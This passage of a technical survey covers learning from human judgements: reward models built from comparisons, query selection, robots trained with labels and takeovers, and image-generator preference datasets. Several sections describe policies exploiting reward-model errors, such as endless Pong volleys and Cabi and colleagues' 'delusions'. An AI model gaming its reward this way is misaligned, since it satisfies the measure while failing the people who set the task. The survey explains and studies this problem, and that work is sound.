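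The policy in this test failed because of which clips the judges saw, not because there were too few judgements. It had about 5,000 comparisons, nearly as many as usual. An untrained policy often misses the ball and rarely wins a point. Suppose it loses a point in one clip out of five and wins one in a thousand. The 5,000 pairs would then contain about 2,000 clips of lost points and only ten of points won. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn that missing the ball is bad, but it has almost no evidence that getting the ball past the opponent is good.

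That reward model gives a nearly perfect score to a policy that returns every ball. None of the early clips would show an endless volley, because the untrained policy could not sustain one. With online feedback, a judge eventually compares a clip of a volley with a clip of a winning shot. The judge picks the winning shot, and the reward model learns to score it higher, which rewards the policy for attacking.

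A reward model is therefore reliable only for the kinds of behaviour that judges have seen, and training changes the behaviour. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever earns the highest predicted reward, including behaviour that the reward model overrates. As the policy gets better at earning high scores, it will find more of these errors. A judge can see them in clips of the policy's latest behaviour, and the judge's answers can correct the reward model.

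Online feedback is less practical because judges have to be available as training proceeds. The contractors in 2017 booked slots in a shared spreadsheet, and their instructions warned that they might have to wait if the server ran out of clips. A second training run may also go wrong in different ways from the first, so researchers can't rely entirely on comparisons from the first.

### What the judging costs

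Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run. About 5,000 comparisons take 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. At the US minimum wage of \$7.25 an hour, that comes to

$$5 \times \$7.25 \approx \$36$$

The researchers rented a computer for about \$700 a month and used it for about a day of training, which cost roughly \$25. Judging cost the other \$36, or 59% of the \$61 total. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved \$18 (about 30%). They concluded that further reductions in human time were already bringing diminishing returns. For the simulated robots, 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each take between 35 minutes and an hour, and cost \$4 to \$7.

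These figures describe an unusually cheap case, with judges on the minimum wage, a simulator that runs much faster than real time and a single successful run. If researchers need ten runs to find good settings, and each needs its own comparisons, the judging takes 50 hours. If the judge is a specialist who charges \$100 an hour, five hours cost \$500, or 20 times as much as the computer. The number of comparisons still matters for tasks like these.

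### Practising before the first judgement and reusing old practice

In the 2017 loop, the first clips show a robot twitching at random, so choosing between them reveals little. The loop also discards the robot's old practice, because an outdated reward model scored it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) changed both.

Their system begins by practising without any judge. During this stage, the robot earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already been in:

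$$r = \ln \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s$ is the current situation and $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest to it among the earlier ones. If the robot has often been in similar situations, the distance is small and so is the reward. After 10,000 steps, the robot moves in varied and coherent ways, so the judge's first comparisons are between behaviours that differ.

The system also stores all its practice and learns from it repeatedly. Suppose the reward model at first gives a hop on one leg a reward of 1, and later comparisons lower this to −1. If the stored reward stayed at 1, the robot would keep learning to hop. PEBBLE therefore rescores every stored step whenever the reward model changes. In tests on a four-legged robot, this rescoring greatly improved the results, and the unsupervised practice improved them further.

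With 1,400 answers from a scripted judge, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also gave their updated version of the 2017 method up to 2,100 answers, but it did not do as well as its underlying learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

They also judged clips themselves. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, down from 900 in 2017. At three to five seconds each, that takes about three or four minutes. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200 comparisons. A walking robot had earned the highest possible score on a hand-written reward by moving on one leg, but after training on another 200 comparisons, it walked on both.

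The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 is not a controlled measurement, because different people judged the flips, perhaps by different standards. Both groups were also researchers judging their own system. But in *Residual Reward Models (2025)*, five volunteers made 400 comparisons of a simulated robot arm opening a window, and PEBBLE struggled to learn the task from them. A system that used the comparisons to improve a rough hand-written reward learned faster and succeeded more often.

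Even that was an easy test of human judgement, because the volunteers saw each clip's total reward above it as a loose guide. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people shift their answers towards such numbers when they see them, so the display probably made the volunteers' choices more consistent.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Asking the most informative questions, which seems sensible when people can answer only a few hundred, has helped less reliably than one might expect. When Christiano and colleagues chose questions at random instead of by disagreement, performance improved on some tasks. They call selection by disagreement a crude approximation, since ideally the system would estimate how much each answer would improve the policy.

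Lee and colleagues compared random choice with disagreement and with entropy, which measures how unsure the reward model is about the answer. If $P$ is the predicted probability that the judge picks the left clip, the entropy is

$$-P\ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

This is highest at $P = 0.5$. Both methods beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler tasks.

One reason is that a reward model can be unsure about a pair because there is nothing to choose between. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, point out that uncertainty may lead the system to ask about a clip in which the robot arm hardly moves. A judge learns nothing useful from it and may answer wrongly. Their system picks pairs that should be easy to tell apart:

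1. It draws pairs of clips at random from past practice.
2. It keeps the pairs with the most movement. If the arm's recorded positions crowd together, it has barely moved, and the system discards the pair.
3. Among the remaining pairs, it chooses those in which the arms move in the most different directions.

If the task is to pick up an apple, a judge can quickly compare an arm that heads for the apple with one that heads away from it. Two arms that take almost the same path are much harder to compare.

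Ni and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door and closing a window. Their system raised the average success rate from 53% to 86% when added to PEBBLE, and from 54% to 97% when added to MRN, another earlier method. The choice of questions accounts for only part of the gain, because the system also gives the robot a bonus for visiting positions that are common in the judged clips and rare in its own practice. The judge in these simulations was a program, which can easily compare two nearly identical clips. The results therefore don't measure how much easier the questions are for people, which was the main argument for choosing them this way, and the gain could be larger with human judges.

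Another approach is to change the practice itself, so that it produces clips worth asking about. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train a model that predicts what will happen after each action. Before the robot moves, the system imagines many possible sequences of actions and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu_r + \lambda_r\sigma_r + \lambda_d\sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu_q + \lambda_q\sigma_q\big)$$

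In this formula, $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward at each of $H$ steps, and $\mu_q$ is the predicted value of everything after them. The $\sigma$ terms measure how uncertain the system is about the reward ($\sigma_r$), the effects of its actions ($\sigma_d$) and the later value ($\sigma_q$). The weights $\lambda$ set how much each uncertainty counts, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The formula therefore favours behaviour that looks promising but is not yet well understood, much as APRIL prefers a risky option to a safe one. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. When choosing its questions, the system similarly favours clips with a high and uncertain reward. When the comparisons run out, it stops exploring in this way and uses the policy it has learned.

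On ten simulated tasks with a scripted judge, the full system's success rate averaged 76.1% over the course of training. Two earlier methods reached about 61%, and a version without any of the uncertainty terms reached 62.6%. A version that used these terms in planning but not in choosing questions averaged 69.3%, so the choice of questions mattered here. Choosing questions by entropy did especially badly, succeeding only 0.1% of the time on a door-opening task where the full system averaged 70.7%.

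This contrast helps to explain the mixed results of earlier methods. Early in training, most of a robot's behaviour is bad, and a reward model's predictions may be very uncertain about which of two useless movements is worse. Asking a person to compare them makes the model more accurate about behaviour that a good policy will never show. Limiting the questions to promising behaviour avoids this wasted effort, but it may miss good behaviour that the model scores too low.

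When each question depends on the last answer, people also have to work one after another. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) select a batch of informative pairs at once, so several judges can work at the same time. This shortens the wait for answers but doesn't reduce the time spent on each comparison.

### Spreading a few judgements over many clips

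The systems that need the fewest human judgements predict most of the answers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with about ten comparisons and a large set of unlabelled recorded clips. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that clips of similar movements get similar numbers.

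The system then matches the unjudged clips to the judged ones using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets at the lowest total distance while giving every clip an equal share of the matching. If unjudged clip A resembles the winner of a comparison and unjudged clip B resembles the loser, A is probably better than B.

Suppose there is only one judged pair, with winner $w$ and loser $l$. Let $m_{wA}$ be the strength of the match between $w$ and A, and so on, with all four strengths adding up to 1. The score in favour of A is

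$$S = \frac{m_{wA}\,m_{lB} - m_{wB}\,m_{lA}}{1/4}$$

If $w$ matches A with a strength of 0.4 and B with 0.1, while $l$ matches A with 0.1 and B with 0.4, the score is (0.16 − 0.01)/0.25 = 0.6. The highest possible score is 1, and a negative score favours B. When there are more judged pairs, the system adds up the evidence from all of them. It discards guesses with scores close to zero and trains an ordinary reward model on the real comparisons and the remaining guesses.

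Luu and colleagues tested this on four sets of simulated walking and hopping and on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. A program supplied the ten comparisons, except in one of the hopping sets, where people did. The averages were:

| Training signal | Walking and hopping (score) | Robot arm (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 comparisons | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 comparisons, spread to other clips | 92.8 | 67.6% |
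| Scripted answers for all the clips | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

Without the guessed answers, the system needed about 50 to 100 comparisons to match the true reward on the walking and hopping tasks, and about 1,000 on the arm tasks. The guesses were less reliable for the arm, since scripted answers to the same questions gave a success rate 12.5 percentage points higher.

A person made five comparisons to train a real robot arm to lift a banana and ten to train it to open a drawer. The arm then lifted the banana in eight out of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven out of ten. With the same comparisons but no guessed answers, it succeeded in five out of ten attempts at each task. Differences of two or three attempts could easily be due to chance, but guessed answers also helped in the simulations.

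In this method, people give all their judgements at the start. That led to the endless volleys in Pong, but it works here because the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts, with an algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions. The policy therefore has little chance to drift into behaviour that was missing from the reward model's training data. It also can't discover anything very different from what is in the recordings. Hopper, for example, would not learn to backflip from a set of clips without any backflips, however well the reward model predicted people's judgements.

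Somebody also has to make the recordings. For each of the two real tasks, the researchers used a keyboard to steer the arm through 50 attempts, about half of which succeeded. This must have taken far longer than making five or ten comparisons, so the number of comparisons alone understates the human effort.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses no human comparisons. Its system measures how far each attempt has advanced through the stages of a few expert demonstrations, and labels the clip in which the robot makes more progress as preferred. This improved policies for several long simulated tasks, but it requires an expert who can perform the task. No such expert exists for a backflip by a one-legged robot, so a person still has to watch the clips.

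## Physical robots trained on human judgement

A physical robot has to practise in real time, whereas a simulated one can practise much faster and start again after every fall. A bad attempt can also damage the physical robot or whatever it is handling. Without a simulator to provide the positions of objects, the robot's reward usually has to come from camera images. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track fluids and accelerometers to measure how far a door had opened. Someone has to install such equipment again for each new task.

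Their robot took about 25,000 steps in four hours. At that speed, the 50 million steps that Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game would take about 11 months without a break. Most physical robots that learn from human judgement therefore start from demonstrations, or at least from examples of success. The judgements then improve a policy that already works some of the time.

### Two early systems

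Singh and colleagues trained robots without demonstrations. For each task, a user supplied 80 images of the finished result, such as a cloth lying smoothly over a box. The researchers trained a success classifier, a model that estimates the probability $p$ that an image shows the completed task. The robot's reward was $\ln p$, which is −4.6 when $p$ is 1%, −0.7 at 50% and almost 0 at 99%. To make the reward rise gradually as the cloth neared the right position, they also trained the classifier on blended images. For example, an equal blend of a success and a failure counted as 50% success.

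A classifier trained only once is easy to fool, like a reward model trained only on early clips. Singh and colleagues kept retraining the classifier with images from the robot's own practice as examples of failure, so a position that the robot often reached lost its high score unless it resembled the user's images. Every 250 or 500 steps, the robot also showed the user the image with the highest $p$ since the last question and asked whether it showed a success. Asking about the images that the classifier was least sure of worked less well. The harm comes from failures that the classifier takes for successes, and those are among the images with the highest scores.

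The success rates over ten trials were:

| Task | Practice | Questions | Neither remedy | Retraining only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Draping is the task whose goal is hardest to write down. When the researchers rewarded the robot only for bringing its gripper to the right place, it moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth. The images were enough for the robot to learn the goal without asking any questions. But the classifier learned only to separate success from failure, and it had no examples showing that one acceptable drape was neater than another.

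Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, saved robot time by storing and reusing over 400 hours of robot practice, including failed attempts, work on other tasks and random movements. To teach the robot a new task, a person first steered it through some examples. People then sketched reward curves over videos of these and other stored attempts. Each curve showed progress from 0 to 1, with a zone at the top marking when the task was complete. One person could score hundreds of frames a minute this way.

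People agreed on which moments of a video were better, but they used the scale differently. The reward model $r$ therefore learned mainly from the order of the scores. If the sketch put frame $y$ more than 0.2 above frame $x$ of the same video, the loss was

$$\max\{0,\; r(x) - r(y) + 0.1\}$$

The loss is zero once the model scores $y$ at least 0.1 above $x$. If it scores $x$ at 0.50 and $y$ at 0.55, the loss is 0.05 and training pushes the scores apart. A second loss pushed the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of all other frames below 0.7.

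The trained model could then score every stored attempt for the new task. For stacking a green block on a red one, people sketched 1,201 attempts, about 3% of the 41,000 in that dataset. A policy learned from the rescored data without moving the robot. In tests, it stacked familiar blocks in 60% of trials and unfamiliar ones in 40%. Other policies lifted a familiar green block in 80% of trials and a cloth in 74%. Each block result is based on only ten trials. Still, the old data clearly mattered, because policies trained only on recordings of their own task failed almost every time.

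The first policies often exploited "delusions", Cabi and colleagues' term for unwanted behaviours that the reward model scores highly. People then sketched rewards for some of these attempts, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Two or three rounds were usually enough. This corrects the reward model as online feedback does, but in batches, so nobody has to wait beside the robot for the next question.

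The team also tried a faster loop, in which a person kept refining the reward while a robot learned to plug in a USB stick. After 100 demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time within eight hours. Sketching suits tasks like this one, which progress steadily towards an end. Cabi and colleagues expect it to work poorly for walking, which repeats the same movements, and for tasks in which speed matters.

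### Peeling with a knife

Peel quality varies continuously. A cut can remove the skin and still produce a strip that is too thick, too short or ragged, so Lin and colleagues needed finer judgements than success or failure.

The robot first had to learn to peel. People steered the arm with a 3D mouse through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on about 33 potatoes. Guiding the arm by hand took 14 seconds a stroke instead of 46. But the arm failed whenever it replayed those hand-guided movements, because its controller could not reproduce how the arm had yielded under the person's hand. A policy therefore learned from the mouse-steered strokes to turn camera images and force readings into knife movements.

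A single expert then judged these demonstrations, rather than the robot's own attempts. For every half-second of a stroke, the expert chose one of six thickness labels, which the researchers converted into a reward $q$:

| Thickness | Reward for apples | Reward for potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Below target | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| On target | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slightly above target | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Above target | 0.3 | 0.1 |
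| Excessive | 0 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

Each stroke also received an overall score from 0 to 9, converted into a second reward $o$ between 0 and 1. A short, thick peel scored 4 and earned 0.4, a long, thick one scored 7 and earned 0.8, and a long, thin one scored 9 and earned 1. The combined reward at each step was

$$r = \begin{cases} q & \text{if } q < 0.1\\ \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,o & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

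with $\alpha$ set to 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. Take an apple stroke with an overall score of 7. Where its thickness is on target, the reward is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.97. Where it is above target, the reward falls to about 0.38, and where it is excessive, to 0. Thickness therefore counts for most of the reward, and even the overall score partly reflects thickness and length.

A reward model learned to predict $r$ from the policy's observations and the action taken. On demonstrations held back from training, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels.

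The last stage improved the policy without changing it. The researchers froze the original network and trained a small second one to add a correction to each of its actions:

$$a^{\text{final}} = a^{\text{base}} + a^{\text{res}}$$

The correction network learned to close the gap between what the original policy would do and what the person had done in the demonstration, with more weight on moments that had a high reward:

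$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|a^{\text{res}}_t - (a_t - a^{\text{base}}_t)\big\|^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big\|a^{\text{res}}_t\big\|^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\beta r_t}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r_t}]}$$

Here $a_t$ is the person's action, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps corrections small.

Suppose that in the same situation, the cut in one demonstration was 1 mm shallower than the original policy would make and received a reward of 1, while the cut in another was 1 mm deeper and received 0. With equal weights, the correction would be zero. If $\beta$ is 2, the weights are 1.76 and 0.24. Ignoring the $\lambda$ term, the best correction is (1.76 − 0.24)/2 = 0.76 mm shallower. The method can only favour good movements already in the demonstrations.

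An annotator rated the robot's peels on the same scale from 0 to 9, and a peel counted as a success if it scored above 3. The results were:

| Policy | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Corrected using thickness labels | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Corrected using overall scores | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
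| Corrected using both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

Lin and colleagues report 100% success on cucumbers, apples and potatoes, and gains of up to 40 percentage points from the human ratings. On apples, success rose from three trials in five to five in five. If the two policies were equally good, there would still be a four in nine chance that both failures fell to the same policy. The rise in the average score from 3.8 to 7.1 is better evidence of an improvement. On cucumbers, the robot already succeeded every time after demonstrations alone, so that result doesn't show whether the human ratings helped.

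In ten trials each on new produce, the cucumber policy succeeded on 50% of zucchini, the apple policy on 90% of pears and the potato policy on 80% of daikon radishes. However, the apple policy failed on potatoes and the potato policy failed on cucumbers.

The tests also used the same rubric as the training, so a high score shows only that the robot learned this one expert's standard. Lin and colleagues leave the study of disagreement between annotators for future work.

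### Success labels for long tasks

Scoring every half-second would be laborious for a task that lasts several minutes. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, needs only one label per attempt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a robot with two arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, it first trained on demonstrations of that task and then went through one or more rounds of the following steps:

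1. The robot attempts the task, and each attempt gets a label of success or failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over the controls to correct mistakes.
2. A value function, a network that predicts future reward, learns from all the attempts so far.
3. The value function estimates which actions sped the task up, and the policy trains on the actions together with these estimates.

People supply the labels, which Amin and colleagues name as one reason their system is not fully autonomous. For the published success rates, human raters judged several aspects of each attempt, and the researchers combined these judgements into one verdict.

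The reward is −1 for every step before the end, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. On attempts that succeed, the value $V$ of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures how much the situation improved over the next 50 steps, or about a second:

$$A = -50 + V_{\text{later}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

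If the value function predicts 400 more steps now and 320 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 500, the advantage is −150. The value function thus turns one label for a whole attempt into an estimate for each moment in it.

The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, but its instruction includes a note on whether each action's advantage was positive or negative. When the robot is in use, the note is always set to positive, much as the operators in Torne and colleagues' experiments ask for high scores on speed or hygiene. The researchers usually labelled roughly the best 40% of actions as positive, but for T-shirts and shorts they labelled only the best 10%, because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow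 policy. They labelled all human corrections as positive.

Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task, the results were:

| Task | Attempts used | Successes per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round, without corrections | Up 50% after two rounds | Over 90% after one round |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, but success stayed below 90% |
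| Making a double espresso | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Failures about halved, with success over 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone and 360 with corrections per round | Doubled after two rounds, after an initial fall | About 90% for folding and labelling |

Each task had a time limit of between 200 and 600 seconds, so slow attempts counted as failures. Most of the remaining failures with boxes were attempts that ran out of time. Part of the improvement was therefore in speed, which can be measured without human judgement. The T-shirt result shows that success labels and practice can improve a policy without corrections.

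Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific fault. They laid out a T-shirt so that the original policy often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed on their own.

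### Taking over the controls

When an expert takes over from a robot, they have judged that its behaviour is bad or about to go wrong, and they show what to do instead. A takeover is therefore a comparison in which the expert's action is preferred to the robot's. This only works if the expert can perform the task.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built around human takeovers. Its reward comes from a classifier that recognises success in images. To train the classifier, a person steers the robot for about five minutes, collecting about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The robot then starts practising with 20 to 30 demonstrations while a person watches. The person takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or into trouble, then hands back control.

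The system stores demonstrations separately from practice and draws half of its training examples from each store. It puts the person's actions during a takeover in both stores but the robot's actions only in the practice store, so the person's actions appear more often in training. The learning algorithm still uses the reward to estimate how well each action will turn out, so unlike methods that simply imitate corrections, it can come to prefer a better action than the person's.

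Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on tasks such as inserting a memory card, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on every individual task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training for most tasks and six hours for the timing belt. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of human takeovers on most tasks. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning.

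Further tests on three tasks separated the effects of takeovers and demonstrations. With neither, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card task, none on the dashboard task and all on the task of flipping an object in a pan. Takeovers mattered most when the robot had to keep adjusting its movements to what it saw. The researchers used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because the movement is too fast for anyone to step in.

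How people take over also affects training. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot. If a person repeatedly rescues the robot from a bad position, the value function assigns that position a high value, even though the robot would fail from there on its own. Short corrections followed by independent practice worked better. Amin and colleagues add that taking over disrupts an attempt, and that even experts correct inconsistently and cannot easily teach subtler qualities such as overall speed. It is still common to start with a few demonstrations and correct the robot as it practises. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, uses 20 demonstrations, followed by corrections with a 3D mouse.

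HIL-SERL never explicitly records that the person preferred one action to another. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, do record this. Their system predicts where the robot will go if it keeps repeating its current action, and shows the predicted path to the person, who can take over before anything goes wrong. If the person does so, the system assumes that they would prefer their own action $a^+$ to the robot's action $a^-$ in the current situation and in each of the next $L$ predicted ones. For every such situation $s$, the loss is

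$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(a^+\mid s) - \beta \ln \pi(a^-\mid s)\big)$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the policy's own probabilities in place of a learned reward. If $\beta$ is 1 and the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.2 and its own 0.6, the model predicts that the person's action wins 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25% of the time. The person did prefer it, so training raises its probability relative to the other.

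Suppose a car is heading for a barrier and the driver steers left. The system learns to prefer steering left both here and at the predicted points closer to the barrier, which the car never reached, so the driver doesn't have to correct the same mistake at each of them. If the prediction horizon $L$ is too large, some of these preferences will be wrong, because a gentle turn that avoids the barrier from far away may be too weak close to it. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the policy can perform than the person. The bound grows with the proportion of wrong preferences and with the difference between the situations the preferences cover and those the policy meets. A longer horizon can reduce this difference but increase the proportion of wrong preferences.

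In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, this method learned faster and needed less human effort than an earlier method based on takeovers. Both real people and trained networks served as the expert. None of the experiments used a physical robot, where the effect of a repeated action could be harder to predict, for example when a cloth folds or a knife slips.

### A fleet of 96 robots

One person can watch only a limited number of robots closely enough to take over in time. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), people used demonstrations and takeovers to train a starting policy. After that, they only labelled attempts as successes or failures, reset the scene and kept watch for safety. All the robots in a fleet practised with one shared policy.

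The policy improves by imitating the fleet's successful attempts, and the failed attempts determine which parts of those successes it trains on most. When an attempt fails, the system takes a clip of up to three seconds that stops just before the end. It searches the successful attempts for moments when the cameras showed a similar scene and the arms were in a similar position. The ten closest matches, extended by a second on each side, appear more often in training. For example, if one robot fumbles a charger, the policy trains more on clips of other robots placing it successfully from a similar position.

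The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not contributed any practice:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before fleet practice | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

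The average rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, compared with about 81% for people steering the robots. Demonstrations alone had averaged only 36.3%, so most of the improvement came from the earlier stage with takeovers. Success labels were enough to make a fairly good policy reliable, but the study does not test whether they could have improved a poor one as much.

Choosing what to practise was important. With 16 robots packing phones, success reached 86.7% with the search for matching moments and only 64.2% without it. The starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, so imitating successes at random made the robot worse. Training with eight robots also gave worse results than the starting policy on this task. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether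 96 robots are better than 16 that practise six times as long.

In the same tests, a robot trained with a version of RECAP packed phones successfully in 75.0% of trials. The comparison may underestimate RECAP because this version had only one round of training. Amin and colleagues found that box assembly got slower after the first round before improving in the second.

The fleet still needed a lot of human work. In one day, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, and people had to label each one and reset the scene. If that took 30 seconds per attempt, the total would be about 82 hours. Steering the robots throughout would have taken people up to 660 hours. A vision-language model might take over the labelling, but a person or machine would still have to put the phones back on the table.

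## Image and video generators trained on human judgement

Training an image generator on human judgement is easier to organise than training a robot, and the datasets are far larger, because the generator can make thousands of pictures without anyone resetting a scene and a judge can compare two of them at a glance. Researchers usually start with a generator already trained on captioned pictures, then use people's choices to change which pictures it tends to make.

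### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes a captioned picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $x_t$, where $t$ runs from 0 for the clean picture to $T$ for pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy picture, the caption $c$ and the number $t$, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error

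$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon\|^2$$

To make a new picture from a prompt (the text a user types), the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes a little of it, and these two steps repeat a few dozen times until a clean picture remains.

The loss treats every captioned picture alike, so the network learns what is typical of the training pictures and not which ones people prefer. The same is true of an adversarial loss. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) notes that changing the loss to fit the data more strictly often makes the pictures look worse.

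### Asking people which picture they prefer

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired trained judges through a data annotation company. They selected 10,000 prompts that real users had typed, each with four to nine generated pictures. The judges rated every picture on how well it matched the prompt, how faithful it looked and whether it was harmless, then ranked the pictures for each prompt from best to worst. Inspectors checked the work and sent back invalid answers. A ranking of $k$ pictures contains $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine pictures give 36. After two months, the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 comparisons.

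Two judges preferred the same picture 65.3% of the time on a separate set of 40 prompts, compared with 50% by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on the comparisons matched the human choice in 65.1% of test pairs, about as often as two judges agreed. Training on 8,000 prompts instead of 1,000 raised this figure by only two percentage points. Xu and colleagues expect more data to help, but a model can't predict people's choices much more reliably than people agree with each other.

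*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. The researchers built a free web app in which a user typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. The researchers blocked users who answered unreasonably fast. The app collected 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users on 66,798 prompts.

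The two teams disagree about who makes the better judge. Xu and colleagues object that clicks from online users are noisy and follow no consistent standard. Kirstain and colleagues reply that a hired judge doesn't know what the person who wrote a prompt had in mind. Kirstain's team asked friends and colleagues to guess which picture the users had chosen, and these outsiders scored 68.0%. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because a tie could earn half a point. PickScore, a reward model trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5%. With 500 test pairs, its lead over the outsiders could be due to chance. The outsiders' score is more informative, because it shows how much of a user's preference can't be inferred from the prompt and the pictures alone. Similarly, extra labels from strangers did not help with "gourmet tuna".

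Researchers still use these choices. The version of Pick-a-Pic in *FestDPO*, a 2026 study of fast generators, has 851,293 pairs, and a similar dataset, HPSv2, has about 798,000 choices. Pick-a-Pic also records which anonymous user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this record to learn the separate tastes of the 631 most active users, instead of one taste for everybody.

A reward model can improve results without changing the generator. The program makes many pictures for a prompt and shows the user only the one the reward model scores highest. When Kirstain and colleagues did this with PickScore, people preferred the selected picture to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Some of the candidates came from prompts with added words such as "award-winning". The drawback is that every rejected picture also takes computing time to generate.

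### Marking the fault

A single score doesn't show which part of a picture went wrong. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, estimated that only about 10% of the pictures in Pick-a-Pic were free of visible faults, such as hands with six fingers or a lamp floating in the air. They asked people to mark the faults on 18,000 of these pictures:

- Judges clicked on any spot that looked implausible or did not match the prompt. Each click covered a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height.
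- They selected the words of the prompt that the picture had left out or got wrong. If the prompt asked for a yellow cat and the picture showed a black one, they selected "yellow".
- They scored plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality from 1 to 5.

Three people judged each picture. The researchers averaged the scores and the marked areas, and took a majority vote on the words. In about 85% of cases, the three scores were within one point of each other.

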